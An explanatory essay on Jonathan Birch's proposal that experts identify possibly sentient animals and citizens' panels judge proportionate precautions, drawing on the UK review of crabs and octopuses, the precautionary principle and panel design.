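# Citizens' Panels and Precautions for Possibly Sentient Animals: Who Should Decide, and Could the Answer Bind AI?

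## Sentience, precaution and citizens' panels: the background

Governments have to make rules about how people may catch, keep and kill animals, even though nobody knows for certain whether many of those animals can suffer. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) proposed that scientists say which animals might suffer and ordinary citizens judge what to do about it. Birch is a philosopher at the London School of Economics who has advised the British government on animal welfare law. His proposal competes with older ones that give the decision to experts, to voters and parliaments, or to bodies in which somebody speaks for the animals. All of these approaches could in principle also apply to rules for AI systems.

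### Boiling a crab

Restaurants and home cooks commonly kill crabs and lobsters by dropping them into boiling water. In Britain, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 made this practice a legal problem. The Act requires ministers to consider how their decisions affect animals, but its first draft covered only vertebrates. After animal welfare organisations objected, the environment department, Defra, asked a team led by Birch to review the evidence on two groups of invertebrates: cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The team reviewed more than 300 studies and, without claiming certainty, recommended that animal welfare law cover both groups. The government then amended its bill.

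According to a passage in Snopes' *Boiling Lobsters Alive May Eventually Be Illegal in the UK* (2021), the team also recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive wherever a more humane method is available, unless the cook first stuns the animal electrically. Based on the evidence at the time, the team thought the most reasonable killing methods were spiking for crabs, splitting the whole body for lobsters, and electrocution with a specialist device.

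Whether crabs can suffer is a very hard scientific question, but whether people should stop boiling them is partly a moral one. Existing law already raises that moral question, because the rules on slaughter in England and Wales forbid causing an animal "avoidable" pain while killing it. In 2026 the Animal Law Foundation and its allies told the Welsh Government in a letter that live boiling is therefore already unlawful. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), they argued that boiling can take several minutes, while a competent person can split a lobster in ten seconds at most.

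The difference between ten seconds and several minutes can be measured, but whether suffering is "avoidable" is a judgement. Nearly all the suffering of crabs in kitchens could be avoided, if necessary by not eating crabs, so the campaigners' argument works only if people ought to accept what the quicker method requires. For crabs they probably should, since it requires a spike and some skill, or a stunning machine. But for a long time no official body made that judgement in public. In its statement on crustacean welfare, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain, a trade body, complained that the government had never given the trade or consumers specific guidance on what the rule means in practice (SAGB, 2026).

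In December 2025, ministers committed in the UK Government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* to guidance saying that live boiling is not acceptable. At the end of March 2026, the responsible minister, Angela Eagle, told Parliament that the guidance was still being developed (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026). A few days earlier she had promised an "evidence-based and proportionate" approach to decapods (Parallel Parliament, *Shellfish*, 2026), where "evidence-based" concerns the scientific question and "proportionate" the moral one.

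The public seems to oppose boiling crustaceans alive, at least in the abstract. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public called live boiling unacceptable if the animals experience pain. Respondents could therefore answer the moral question without deciding whether crustaceans feel pain. The question as reported also mentions no burden on anyone, and one would expect people to disagree more about precautions that impose one. Live boiling is an easy case, but Birch also thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming outright and to require licences for insect farms, which would close or burden businesses. He offers these as proposals for public debate and says it would be a mistake for any government to adopt them straight away.

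### What sentience means

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A sentient creature must first be able to have experiences, which means there is "something it is like", in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, to be that creature. A child chasing a ball has a point of view, unlike the ball. Some of the creature's experiences must also have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced a raw feeling with no content, something like static on a television screen. An animal with only that feeling would be conscious, but by this definition it would not be sentient unless the feeling were pleasant or unpleasant.

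Sentience in this sense requires neither intelligence nor a sense of self. Some scientists use the word much more loosely. One team grew about a million neurons on a grid of electrodes and got them to improve at the video game Pong. In 2022 the team announced that the neurons exhibited "sentience", by which it meant a kind of adaptive response to sensory input. Birch objects that all living cells probably meet this standard, including those of a brain-dead patient, which makes the word too broad to help decide whom the law should protect.

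Nobody can observe sentience in the stricter sense. However much a biologist learns about a crab's nerves, that knowledge does not seem to explain why any of their activity should feel like something to the crab. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, and they disagree about which signs count. Birch does not expect this uncertainty to be resolved in time to help, so he asks experts to judge only whether an animal is a "sentience candidate", roughly one whose sentience is too realistic a possibility to ignore.

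### Precaution, and the trouble with it

The usual advice in such a position is to err on the side of caution. In environmental policy, this advice is formalized as the precautionary principle, whose classic wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Birch (2017) adapted the principle for animals in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*. In Birch's version, as quoted in a commentary by the philosopher Jones, the threat is a seriously bad outcome for animal welfare, and the uncertainty is about whether the animals are sentient.

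Critics often object that precautionary principles are either trivial or paralysing, which Daniel Steel calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. On a weak reading, the principle means only that uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat, which no reasonable person denies. On a strong reading, it requires precautions against every serious hazard that is scientifically plausible, including hazards created by precautions, so it can forbid the same measures it requires. For example, surgeons give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, but widespread use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so the strong principle both recommends and forbids the prescription. Steel considers setting a minimum standard of evidence below which a danger does not count, but rejects this solution because a precaution's side effects may also meet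 the standard. The critical essay *Precautions & nature* puts the number of definitions of the principle at twenty or more, ranging from the trivial to the paralysing.

For animals the complaint is slightly different. Almost any measure fits the advice to "err on the side of caution", whether it is a leaflet for restaurants, a ban on live boiling or the closure of the crab fisheries. Few people fear that protecting crabs will end in disaster. Birch himself makes the point about vagueness against people who think the advice settles what to do. The phrase "cost-effective" in the formal principle doesn't settle it either, because it leaves open how much cost, and to whom, is justified by a given reduction in the risk of suffering.

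By 2024 Birch had stopped relying on any general precautionary principle, and he doubts that any such principle is true. He now argues for caution on the grounds that one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. People who treat a sentient being as though it felt nothing tend to do it terrible harm, while people who protect a being that feels nothing waste money and attention, which is usually less serious and easier to control. This argument is persuasive when applied to how kitchens treat crabs, but less so where a precaution would deprive many people of their livelihoods, and Birch accepts that precautions can go too far.

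In Birch's account, precautions are limited by proportionality: a precaution should do enough about a risk without imposing more harm or cost than is reasonably needed. Steel also regards proportionality as the key to answering the dilemma objection, but finds the usual statements of it too vague to answer it. Birch tries to make it definite with the four PARC tests, which a panel can apply to a proposed measure. But no instrument measures whether a ban is proportionate. Somebody has to weigh the minutes of agony a crab may suffer against a cook's convenience or a fisherman's income, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

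### How a citizens' panel works

Birch wants a citizens' panel to do that weighing. This is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Larger panels are generally called "citizens' assemblies" and small ones are sometimes called "citizens' juries", though usage also varies by place.

A government, parliament or other public body commissions the panel and sets its question. Organisers then usually recruit in two steps. They first send invitations to randomly chosen people or addresses, and most recipients never reply. Those who do reply are rarely typical of the country, so the organisers run a second lottery among them. This one is stratified, which means they decide beforehand how many women, young people, residents of each region and so on the panel needs, and draw names until those places are full. Choosing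 people by lot is called sortition, and DemocracyNext, an institute that campaigns for such panels, pairs it with deliberation and rotation. Stratified selection corrects only for the traits that organisers include, so a panel can match the census on age and sex and still have too many members who were already fond of animals.

The size of a panel is a compromise between sampling and deliberation. Polling companies prefer samples of at least 1,000 people, but that is too many for a conversation, and Birch puts the best size for deliberation at about 10 to 25. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has suggested a minimum of 150 members for the whole body, and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero first suggested 300 and later 450. Birch settles on at least 150, with a design he calls fission-fusion. All the members hear the evidence together, split into small groups to question experts further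 and argue among themselves, and then come back together to vote.

The learning stage attracts the most suspicion. Birch once feared "expertise laundering", in which experts feed a panel their own opinions and get them back as the will of the people. He changed his mind in 2021 and 2022, when he answered questions from panels that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had convened on genome editing. Members deferred to the experts on the science but disagreed with them on many questions of value. They saw, for instance, that editing farm animals to resist disease might entrench intensive farming when the better course was to reverse it. His account is one expert's testimony, so it shows that such a panel can work, but not how often it does.

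After the vote, the recommendations go back to whoever commissioned the panel, and they are usually not binding. Guerrero and Landemore are among those who would let such panels make law, but Birch thinks elected representatives should remain free to carry out, amend or reject a panel's recommendations.

### Two kinds of legitimacy

A recommendation from a panel of 150 people needs legitimacy if millions of others are expected to accept it. There are two kinds of legitimacy, which are easily confused. A decision procedure has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to make binding or authoritative decisions. It has perceived legitimacy to the extent that people accept its decisions as rightly made. A president who rigs an election and hides it well has high perceived legitimacy but no normative legitimacy, while a scrupulously fair panel that newspapers ridicule may be in the opposite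 position. Surveys can measure how far people accept a panel's decisions, but showing that people ought to accept them requires an argument.

Philosophers usually trace normative legitimacy to either a fair procedure or good results. Under a fair procedure, everybody had an equal vote or an equal chance in the lottery, so the losers cannot complain about how they lost. Good results are roughly why people accept the authority of a competent air traffic controller whom they had no part in choosing. Most institutions claim some of each.

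Decisions about animals are harder to justify by either fair procedure or good results. A procedure can be fair among humans and still leave out the animals, who have the most at stake. Good results are unusually hard to demonstrate because, as Birch observes, the consequences of these decisions depend on facts that nobody is in a position to know, perhaps not even in hindsight. For example, if crabs feel nothing, a ban on boiling them prevented no suffering, but we may never find out whether that is the case.

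### The puzzle and four answers

It is unclear who has the right to decide. Animals cannot vote or tell us what they would tolerate. Scientists can judge how seriously to take the possibility that a crab suffers, but they have no mandate to decide what a cook should have to do to prevent it. Voters have a mandate, but most of them eat animals and so have an interest in the harm. Political parties have a strong incentive to favour current voters over everyone else. Birch notes that democracies are often accused of neglecting prisoners, children and future generations for this reason, and crabs are in a weaker position than any of these groups. Choosing people by lot does not obviously help, because a random sample of people who like cheap meat would share the voters' interest in the harm.

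Birch proposes a hybrid procedure in which experts assess which beings may be sentient and a citizens' panel judges which precautions are proportionate. Others want experts to choose the precautions too, arguing that people who understand the animals and the industries will choose better than amateurs. Defenders of electoral democracy argue that only voters, and the parliaments they can dismiss, have the right to impose the burdens of these precautions on everybody. Some theorists of animal politics argue that no group of humans can decide fairly for animals unless some of its members are assigned to represent the animals.

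## How experts would decide which beings may be sentient

The experts in Birch's procedure only have to judge whether the evidence is good enough that people ought to start discussing precautions. Birch has described this threshold in three ways since 2017, changing it in response to critics and after advising the British government.

### One good experiment

In 2017 Birch divided his precautionary principle for animals into two rules, BAR and ACT. BAR set the standard of evidence for a whole order of animals, a biological grouping such as the decapods. An order met the standard if at least one sound experiment, with a statistically significant result, showed at least one "credible indicator" of sentience in at least one of its species. Under ACT, lawmakers should then aim to cover all animals in that order under animal protection law.

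Few signs of sensitivity counted as credible indicators of sentience. Many animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damaging stimuli, but these cells can respond without the animal feeling anything. Birch wanted evidence that the animal combines information about the damage with information about other things it values. Hermit crabs given electric shocks inside their shells in experiments, for example, weigh the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell when deciding whether to leave.

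Birch made the rule rigid because of an earlier dispute about decapods. In 2005 an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority advised that the evidence clearly showed decapods could feel pain. In 2009 British bioscience organisations replied that "extensive studies" had produced no such evidence. The European Union left decapods out of its 2010 directive on research animals. Birch (2017) argues in *Refining the precautionary framework* that both statements were wrong. In his view, the panel had overstated its case by relying on experiments with opiates that other researchers later failed to replicate, while the "extensive studies" did not exist and the newest experiments pointed towards sentience. Birch thought each side had exaggerated in the direction of what it cared about, so he wanted a fixed standard that both could accept in advance.

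For this reason Birch refused to admit anecdotes as evidence. Heather Browning, who later worked with him on the government review, had argued that repeated anecdotes from reliable observers should count. Birch agreed that they can be useful to scientists who only want to understand behaviour, but replied that in a dispute over legislation the other side will always question the observer's reliability. He also rejected Simon Leadbeater's proposal to presume that all animals are sentient until somebody shows otherwise, because nobody knows what evidence of non-sentience would look like.

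Three other commentators, Culum Brown, Jon Mallatt and Michael Woodruff, objected that one indicator was too few. In response, Birch amended ACT so that one indicator may call for urgent research instead of immediate protection. He still would not accept doing nothing, because governments had cited weak early evidence as a reason to set aside the question of decapods, and then did not reopen it when better evidence arrived.

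Shelley Adamo raised the more awkward problem that computers can do some of the learning that researchers treat as a sign of sentience in animals. For example, an artificial neural network controlling a robotic rat learned to complete a water maze designed for real rats. Birch answered that he was not entirely sure such networks feel nothing, so they do not prove that this kind of learning is possible without sentience. His answer is correct, but it gives no reason to trust the learning as a sign of sentience. This kind of doubt is a serious problem for a rule that lets one indicator decide the matter, and Birch's next method considered eight indicators together.

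### Octopuses and crabs under review

When Defra asked for advice on cephalopods and decapods, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) needed criteria for assessing the studies. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, they revised seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. They found some too narrow. One required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might regulate pain with different chemicals. They found others too easy to satisfy. An animal could meet one by responding to a harmful stimulus much as a human would, but people pull their hand off a hot stove before they feel pain, so the same reflex in a crab would be weak evidence of pain.

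The new list has eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. For each of ten groups of animals, the team recorded how confident it was that the animals met each criterion. The table gives the results for three groups. "True crabs" include most familiar crabs but not hermit crabs, and the penaeid shrimps include the species that shops often sell as king prawns.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
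|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar substances change the response to harm | High | Very high | Medium |
| 5. Trade-offs between a threat and a reward | Medium | Low | Low |
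| 6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. Learning to associate events, beyond becoming more or less sensitive to a stimulus | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. Valuing painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

"Low" confidence means that the evidence is thin or poor, and the team stressed that it does not mean the animal probably fails the criterion. The team judged the overall evidence of sentience by counting the criteria that it concluded, with high or very high confidence, an animal met. It called the evidence "very strong" for seven or more criteria, "strong" for five or six, and "substantial" for three or four. By this count, octopuses met seven, true crabs five, squid and cuttlefish four each, and hermit crabs, clawed lobsters and crayfish three each. Penaeid shrimps met only the first criterion.

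An experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook contributed much of the octopus score. Crook gave small octopuses a choice of three chambers with different wall patterns. She injected some of them with acetic acid and confined them in the chamber they had originally preferred. They scraped at the injected skin and afterwards avoided that chamber. When Crook treated the injury with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, the octopuses stopped scraping and came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Recordings showed prolonged activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain after the acid, and the lidocaine silenced it. Each group had only seven or eight animals, but the result is hard to explain as a reflex. If the octopuses had merely linked a wall pattern with acid, one would expect the pattern to set off scraping, but instead their preference between chambers changed.

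The evidence for decapods includes experiments on crayfish at the University of Bordeaux. Crayfish stressed by electric fields became reluctant to enter the brightly lit arms of a maze. Chlordiazepoxide, a human anti-anxiety drug, restored their willingness to explore, while an injection of salt water did not. The experimenters called the crayfish's state "anxiety-like". Birch and his team counted this result as evidence, but not as proof that crayfish feel anxious.

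No single criterion settles whether an animal is sentient. The team meant the criteria to work like symptoms of a disease, which can make a diagnosis more likely even if doctors disagree about the mechanism. Similarly, a scientist who takes any of several theories of sentience seriously should treat the criteria as evidence. After thirty commentaries on the published framework, the team tightened the seventh criterion to exclude the simplest kind of conditioning, which a rat's spinal cord can perform even when disconnected from the brain.

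The team was never confident that a group failed a criterion. Schnell, a member of the team, reported the same pattern in a later update on cephalopods. The grades therefore partly reflect how much scientists have studied each group. Octopuses and true crabs have been studied at length, but hardly anybody has looked for signs of sentience in penaeid shrimps. This makes the method much better at adding animals to a list than at ruling them out, although the team expected some animals, such as jellyfish, to clearly fail if anyone reviewed them.

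### What the team recommended

The team recommended covering all cephalopods and decapods, even the shrimps that met only one of its eight criteria. It had considered protecting only the better-supported of the two decapod suborders, the Pleocyemata, which contains crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps. It decided against this because few civil servants know what the Pleocyemata are, and a law for every government department had to be easy to apply. The team also argued that a broad law would be consistent with how lawmakers already protect all mammals, on evidence that comes largely from laboratory rats and a few other species. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the habit of generalising to whole classes of animals partly to precedent and legislative simplicity.

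Birch and his colleagues went beyond the question of sentience. Besides the restrictions on boiling, they wanted Britain to restore a ban on declawing, in which fishermen remove a crab's claws and return the animal to the water. They also recommended banning the sale of live decapods to untrained buyers. For cephalopods, they could find no slaughter method that was humane and commercially viable on a large scale, so they asked for research and codes of practice. They were convinced that high-welfare octopus farming is impossible because octopuses are solitary and often attack one another in confinement. They suggested that the government could consider banning imports of farmed octopus.

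Under the hybrid procedure, a citizens' panel would have judged whether these recommendations about fishermen, shops and farms were proportionate. Instead, Defra chose two outside experts to review the report by Birch and colleagues, and ministers then decided what to do with it, without a panel. The British case therefore tested only the scientific half of the procedure. It shows that a government will act on a carefully graded assessment with its uncertainty stated, at least when the immediate request is to widen a definition in a bill.

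### A question that experts can answer

The review still spoke of "evidence of sentience", which invites the question of whether the animals are sentient. By 2024 Birch had replaced that question, because an advisory body that insists on answering it must either adopt one controversial theory or wait indefinitely. He asks instead whether a being is a sentience candidate, which requires two things:

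- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being.
- The evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

A being doesn't have to be probably sentient to be a candidate. The first condition requires positive evidence, because scientists can't conclusively rule out sentience in anything. The word "irresponsible" in that condition is a value judgement, as Birch acknowledges and critics emphasise. The second condition is practical, because a panel has nothing to assess if nobody knows what harms an animal or what would help it.

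Some beings fall short of candidature only because the research hasn't been done. Birch calls such a being an investigation priority if further research could plausibly lead experts to recognise it as a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one. This develops his 2017 concession that a single indicator may justify research before protection. Passing the test under ACT led to legal protection, whereas candidature leads only to a discussion of what is proportionate, which may end in a decision to do nothing. Birch can therefore keep the bar for candidature low without committing anyone to an expensive law.

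### Agreeing about what might be true

Experts with incompatible theories still have to agree on the list of candidates. Birch thinks they can do so through a meta-consensus, an idea he borrows from political theory. People who disagree about which view is right may agree on which views are realistic enough to take seriously. He proposes five such views about the brain, from the narrowest to the widest:

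1. Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It requires mechanisms special to the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so only mammals are sentient.
3. Mammals need the neocortex, but other brain structures can do the same job in other animals, as perhaps in birds.
4. The midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, can support a minimal form of sentience with its neighbouring structures, but only in vertebrates.
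5. The midbrain can support it, and so can structures that do similar work in other animals, including insects.

Birch considers views outside this range too unrealistic to guide policy. A theory that made sentience depend on language would be too narrow, since people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often later describe vividly what they experienced without it. A large number of neurons also does not make a brain region a realistic candidate for the seat of experience. The cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop otherwise normal cognition.

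Midbrain theories do the most to widen the range of animals that might be sentient. In the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's version, the midbrain and connected regions combine what an animal senses with what its body needs. They use this to maintain a running model of the animal in its surroundings, which helps it choose what to do next. Merker thinks this is enough for experience. All vertebrates have these regions, even lampreys, whose lineage is among the oldest. So if Merker might be right, a fish might be sentient even though it has no neocortex. A scientist who believes that only mammals are sentient can accept the fish as a candidate without giving up that belief, as long as she agrees that serious evidence supports the rival theory.

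So the most inclusive credible theory, not the most popular one, largely determines which animals reach a panel. That suits a precautionary procedure, but it makes the result depend heavily on which theories experts count as credible. Birch infers the meta-consensus from published theories and the evidence for them, not from a poll of the field. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which nearly 600 academics have signed, is some evidence that he has the range about right, because it recognises at least a realistic possibility of sentience in insects. But its signatories are not a random sample of scientists, and insects qualify only on fairly permissive assumptions.

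### Candidates and priorities

Birch's classification of animals, as of 2024, is as follows:

- **Sentience candidates:** all adult vertebrates, including all fishes; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; decapods of the suborder Pleocyemata; and all adult insects.
- **Investigation priorities:** the other decapod suborder, which includes the penaeid shrimps; insect larvae; young and larval fishes; spiders; gastropods, such as snails and slugs; and nematode worms.

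He places plants and single-celled organisms in neither class because he finds no evidence that makes their sentience more than speculation. He thinks bivalves are much further from being sentience candidates than snails are.

Insects are the boldest entry. Bumblebees accept more heat from a feeding pad when the sugar solution on it is sweeter, and they choose before they feel the heat. Honeybees can remember which arms of a maze they have already searched. Most insect species have never been tested this way, so Birch relies on anatomy for those. All adult insects have a brain structure called the central complex, which Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue functions much like the vertebrate midbrain. This similarity supports sentience only if sentience depends on the general kind of computation and not on the biological details of how a brain performs it, which many scientists doubt.

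Birch includes every adult insect mainly for consistency. He accepts sharks and lampreys largely because they share midbrain structures with better-studied fishes, and refusing insects the same inference would be a double standard. He admits that someone who finds all insects too many could demote the sharks and lampreys instead. The choice matters greatly because there are about 45,000 vertebrate species and at least a million insect species. Birch expects that different expert panels could reasonably disagree here, so he also recommends some provisional protection for investigation priorities, so that less depends on their choice.

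Birch thinks generosity should stop short of counting a nematode behaviour that looks like the trade-off in the fifth criterion, because nothing in the worm seems to represent the two options and compare them. A hungry nematode will cross a dry, harmful surface to reach food. Researchers have traced this behaviour to hunger directly damping a neuron that detects threats, apparently through a single connection.

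Lane and Clayton, in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, object that Birch identifies candidates mainly through criteria focused on pain, even though he insists that sentience is more than pain. The criticism applies more to the 2021 review than to the book, where much of the case for insects comes from memory, learning and brain structure. Their proposal is more useful than their criticism. They would keep the eight criteria for establishing that an animal's welfare is at stake, then use a framework with five dimensions of conscious experience to work out how captivity impoverishes the life of each kind of animal. They want the results to inform legal standards of care, which experts would help write and regularly review. A standard that prevented only pain might let a farmer keep an octopus in a bare tank as long as it was uninjured.

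### Recognition without protection

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, as amended, covers some animals that are not on Birch's list of candidates, including penaeid shrimps and nautiluses, but it leaves out insects. The Act imposes its duty on ministers, so it does not by itself prohibit anything a cook or fisherman does.

The Act also created the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare. Ministers must answer its reports with a written statement. The committee does not work on the definition of sentience, so it does not ordinarily assess new candidates for sentience.

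The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026) compares the Act with older laws and shows that they cover different animals. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, still covers only vertebrates, although ministers can extend it. The law on animal experiments covers cephalopods but not decapods, so a researcher may perform a painful procedure on a crab without a licence or an ethical review. Regulations on farmed animals exclude fish, while the Zoo Licensing Act 1981 has always included insects.

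The committee recommended using the 2022 definition in all the main welfare laws and creating clear processes to review new evidence of sentience. It also said that sentient animals should receive equivalent protection in every setting where people use them. That is a moral principle, and a citizens' panel might reject it, for example by letting medical researchers do things to crabs that restaurants could not. Ministers did not have to reply because the opinion was not a formal report, as the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) explained in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. In November 2026, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate advisory body, still listed its own review of decapod welfare among projects for later.

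On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to Defra's ministers. They asked for consistent protection, under existing laws, for the animals that the 2022 Act recognises, and for a transparent process to determine when new evidence should trigger a formal review of whether to add more animals (Veit, 2026, in *Breaking News*). Ministers can extend the list under the Act, but there is no standing process for deciding when to consider it. The signatories, who included Andrew Crump, who helped write the 2021 review, were especially concerned about farmed insects.

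The review of crabs and octopuses happened only because campaigners objected to a bill. A standing process would fix this weakness by giving scientists a regular occasion to decide whether, say, the larvae of black soldier flies had become candidates. Farmers usually kill these insects before they reach adulthood, so a verdict on the adults would barely affect the industry. But even a clear verdict on the larvae would not settle what insect farms should have to do for them, and the letter proposes no procedure for deciding that.

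## How a citizens' panel would judge precautions

Once experts recognise an animal as a sentience candidate, someone has to work out what people should do for it. Birch argues that a citizens' panel should do this, based on three principles that he thinks people of almost any religious or ethical outlook could accept.

### A duty most people already accept

Under the first principle, people should at least avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, such as torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous if the activity is defensible but the people doing it fail to take proportionate precautions. Farming and medical research count as defensible because at least one reasonable ethical view gives a strong reason for each.

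Other philosophers had already looked for common ground of this kind, including Federico Zuolo, who proposed that people should minimise animal suffering "as much as reasonably possible". Birch thinks this goes well beyond what people agree on, since it is always reasonably possible to stop what you are doing. People could give up driving to spare the animals that cars hit, but few believe they have to. A duty to take proportionate steps is easier to share, because a Jain, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all accept it for their own reasons, even though they will disagree about what it requires.

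The second principle extends the duty to animals that may or may not be sentient. It is reckless or negligent to make a decision that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer without first considering which precautions would be proportionate. A chef who boils crabs without looking into the evidence is negligent, and one who knows the evidence but disregards it is reckless, even if he doubts that crabs feel anything. Governments should also reach a decision rather than leave the matter open indefinitely. They may decide to do nothing, for example if dust mites became candidates and there were no worthwhile way to help them.

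The third principle is that judgements of proportionality should come from an informed, democratic and inclusive process, which governments should repeat periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears. Birch offers a citizens' panel as an example of such a process. Someone could accept all three principles and still prefer a parliamentary committee, so choosing a panel requires a separate argument.

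The legal scholar Adenitire objects that seeking consensus between such different outlooks may produce a "lowest-common-denominator" standard of protection for animals. Including academic views that deny animals any moral status could lower the standard further. The objection is only partly fair, because the principles are meant to start a discussion, and a panel may recommend far more than the minimum. But the definition of "defensible" favours existing practice. Birch lets the most inclusive credible theory largely settle which animals might be sentient, but he counts a use of animals as defensible if it is acceptable on just one sufficiently permissive view. A panel on crab fishing would therefore start by looking for precautions that make the fishing acceptable, and would consider ending it only if none of them were enough.

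### The tyranny of expert values

Birch draws his main argument for a panel from the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools as soon as practicable, so that COVID-19 patients would not overwhelm intensive care units. One advisory paper called a strategy that included closures "the only viable strategy at the current time".

A forecast of how many patients will need intensive care is a scientific finding. The advice to close schools also depended on a value judgement, because closures would harm children, who were at very low risk from the virus. Sarah Lewis and colleagues later listed dangers including lost learning, isolation, a greater risk of abuse and neglect, and, in the long run, lower incomes and shorter lives. The advisers had implicitly judged that these harms mattered less than the harm to vulnerable patients if hospitals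 ran out of beds.

Birch objects that a few scientists had to use their own values to make a trade-off affecting the whole country, and that no democratic process examined those values. He calls this the tyranny of expert values. He does not say the scientists were wrong. The government later decided the same trade-off both ways, keeping schools open during the November 2020 lockdown and closing them again in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading.

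The case shows how a value judgement can be mistaken for a scientific one. It is a weaker argument for citizens' panels, because nobody could have consulted on the options, recruited 150 people and held a six-day meeting while infections were doubling every few days. Animal welfare policy rarely moves that fast. Since 2005, European governments have had official advice that decapods can feel pain, so a panel on crabs would have caused little delay.

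Birch thinks adding moral philosophers to the advisory committee would not solve the problem. Philosophers know the main ethical traditions and can explain where they conflict, but he sees no reason to think they have special knowledge of how much weight each value should get. Even if they did, they could not make their answer democratically legitimate. He also rejects leaving the decision to a common measure of welfare, because whoever designs the measure has to decide what counts as welfare.

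The alternative is to find out what the public would choose if it knew enough. Birch argues that a democracy should settle conflicts of value democratically, but that a whole population cannot study every question about crabs or insect farms. A large enough random sample has roughly the same mix of values as the population. If its members learn the relevant facts and have time to debate, their decision should be close to what the whole population would have decided under the same conditions.

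A panel's vote only approximates how an informed public would vote. For a random sample of 150 people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. If 75 per cent of a panel supports a measure, an informed public would probably support it too, but if only 54 per cent does, a different sample could easily have produced the opposite result. The true margin is probably wider, because people who deliberate in the same small group influence one another. Real panels also aren't purely random samples. Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that people who never vote are also unlikely to volunteer for a citizens' assembly.

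Ordinary people also know things that experts may not. W. E. B. Du Bois argued for universal suffrage partly because "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". A panel can pool what 150 people know about pain, work and being short of money. But none of them knows what it is like to be a crab in boiling water. Birch accepts this limit and adds that a panel of experts would have the same problem. So for animals he relies mostly on the democratic argument that nobody has a better claim to judge the precautions.

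In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he adds that people drawn by lot, who go home after a week, would be harder to lobby than experts. Industries lobby experts much as they lobby politicians, and specialists in a field can come to share assumptions that outsiders would question. The protection against lobbying would weaken if panels became powerful enough to be worth the effort.

### Six days

Well before the panel meets, officials and scientific advisers draw up a shortlist of feasible options and publish it for open consultation. After finalising the list, the organisers recruit about 150 people by stratified lottery.

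On the first day, experts explain the risk and what might happen if the government did nothing. The members then decide whether to co-opt people who can speak for badly affected groups. Next, they hear from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and stakeholders, and apply the first of the four PARC tests. They apply one of the remaining tests on each of the next three days. Each day begins with presentations and ends with a vote, and in between the members deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. Days five and six are for the final recommendations, which a secretariat drafts and the members debate and vote on. They may reach a consensus or decide by majority.

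Under Birch's design, the panel can co-opt enough members of an affected group, such as a fishing village, to put one at every table. If only one or two people in the room know how a measure would affect the group, most tables will deliberate without them. Birch considered inviting such people only as expert witnesses, but he thinks one of them could fairly object that she is more than a source of information and wants to be there when the panel votes. A panel of 150 would have between 6 and 15 tables, so a group would need 6 to 15 extra seats, giving it at most about a tenth of the votes.

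Members co-opted onto the panel sometimes have to speak for people who cannot attend, as relatives might for patients with brain injuries. The panel could also co-opt people to represent animals, or decline to. Birch prefers to leave that choice to the panel because he wants the wider public to trust the result, but theorists of animal representation doubt that an optional seat is enough.

### Who writes the list of options

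Birch feared expertise laundering, in which a panel merely repeats its experts' opinions. Taking part in the panels on genome editing eased that fear, but laundering can also happen before a panel meets, if experts choose what it may vote on.

Birch's example is Climate Assembly UK, a national citizens' assembly that reported in 2020. In each policy area, experts drew up a short list of proposals for members to discuss. As far as he could tell, the lists left out radical plans such as the Green Party's, which combined a carbon tax of £500 a tonne by 2030 with a universal basic income and a reform of the money system. Because members chose from moderate proposals, we can't tell from their choices whether they would have preferred something stronger.

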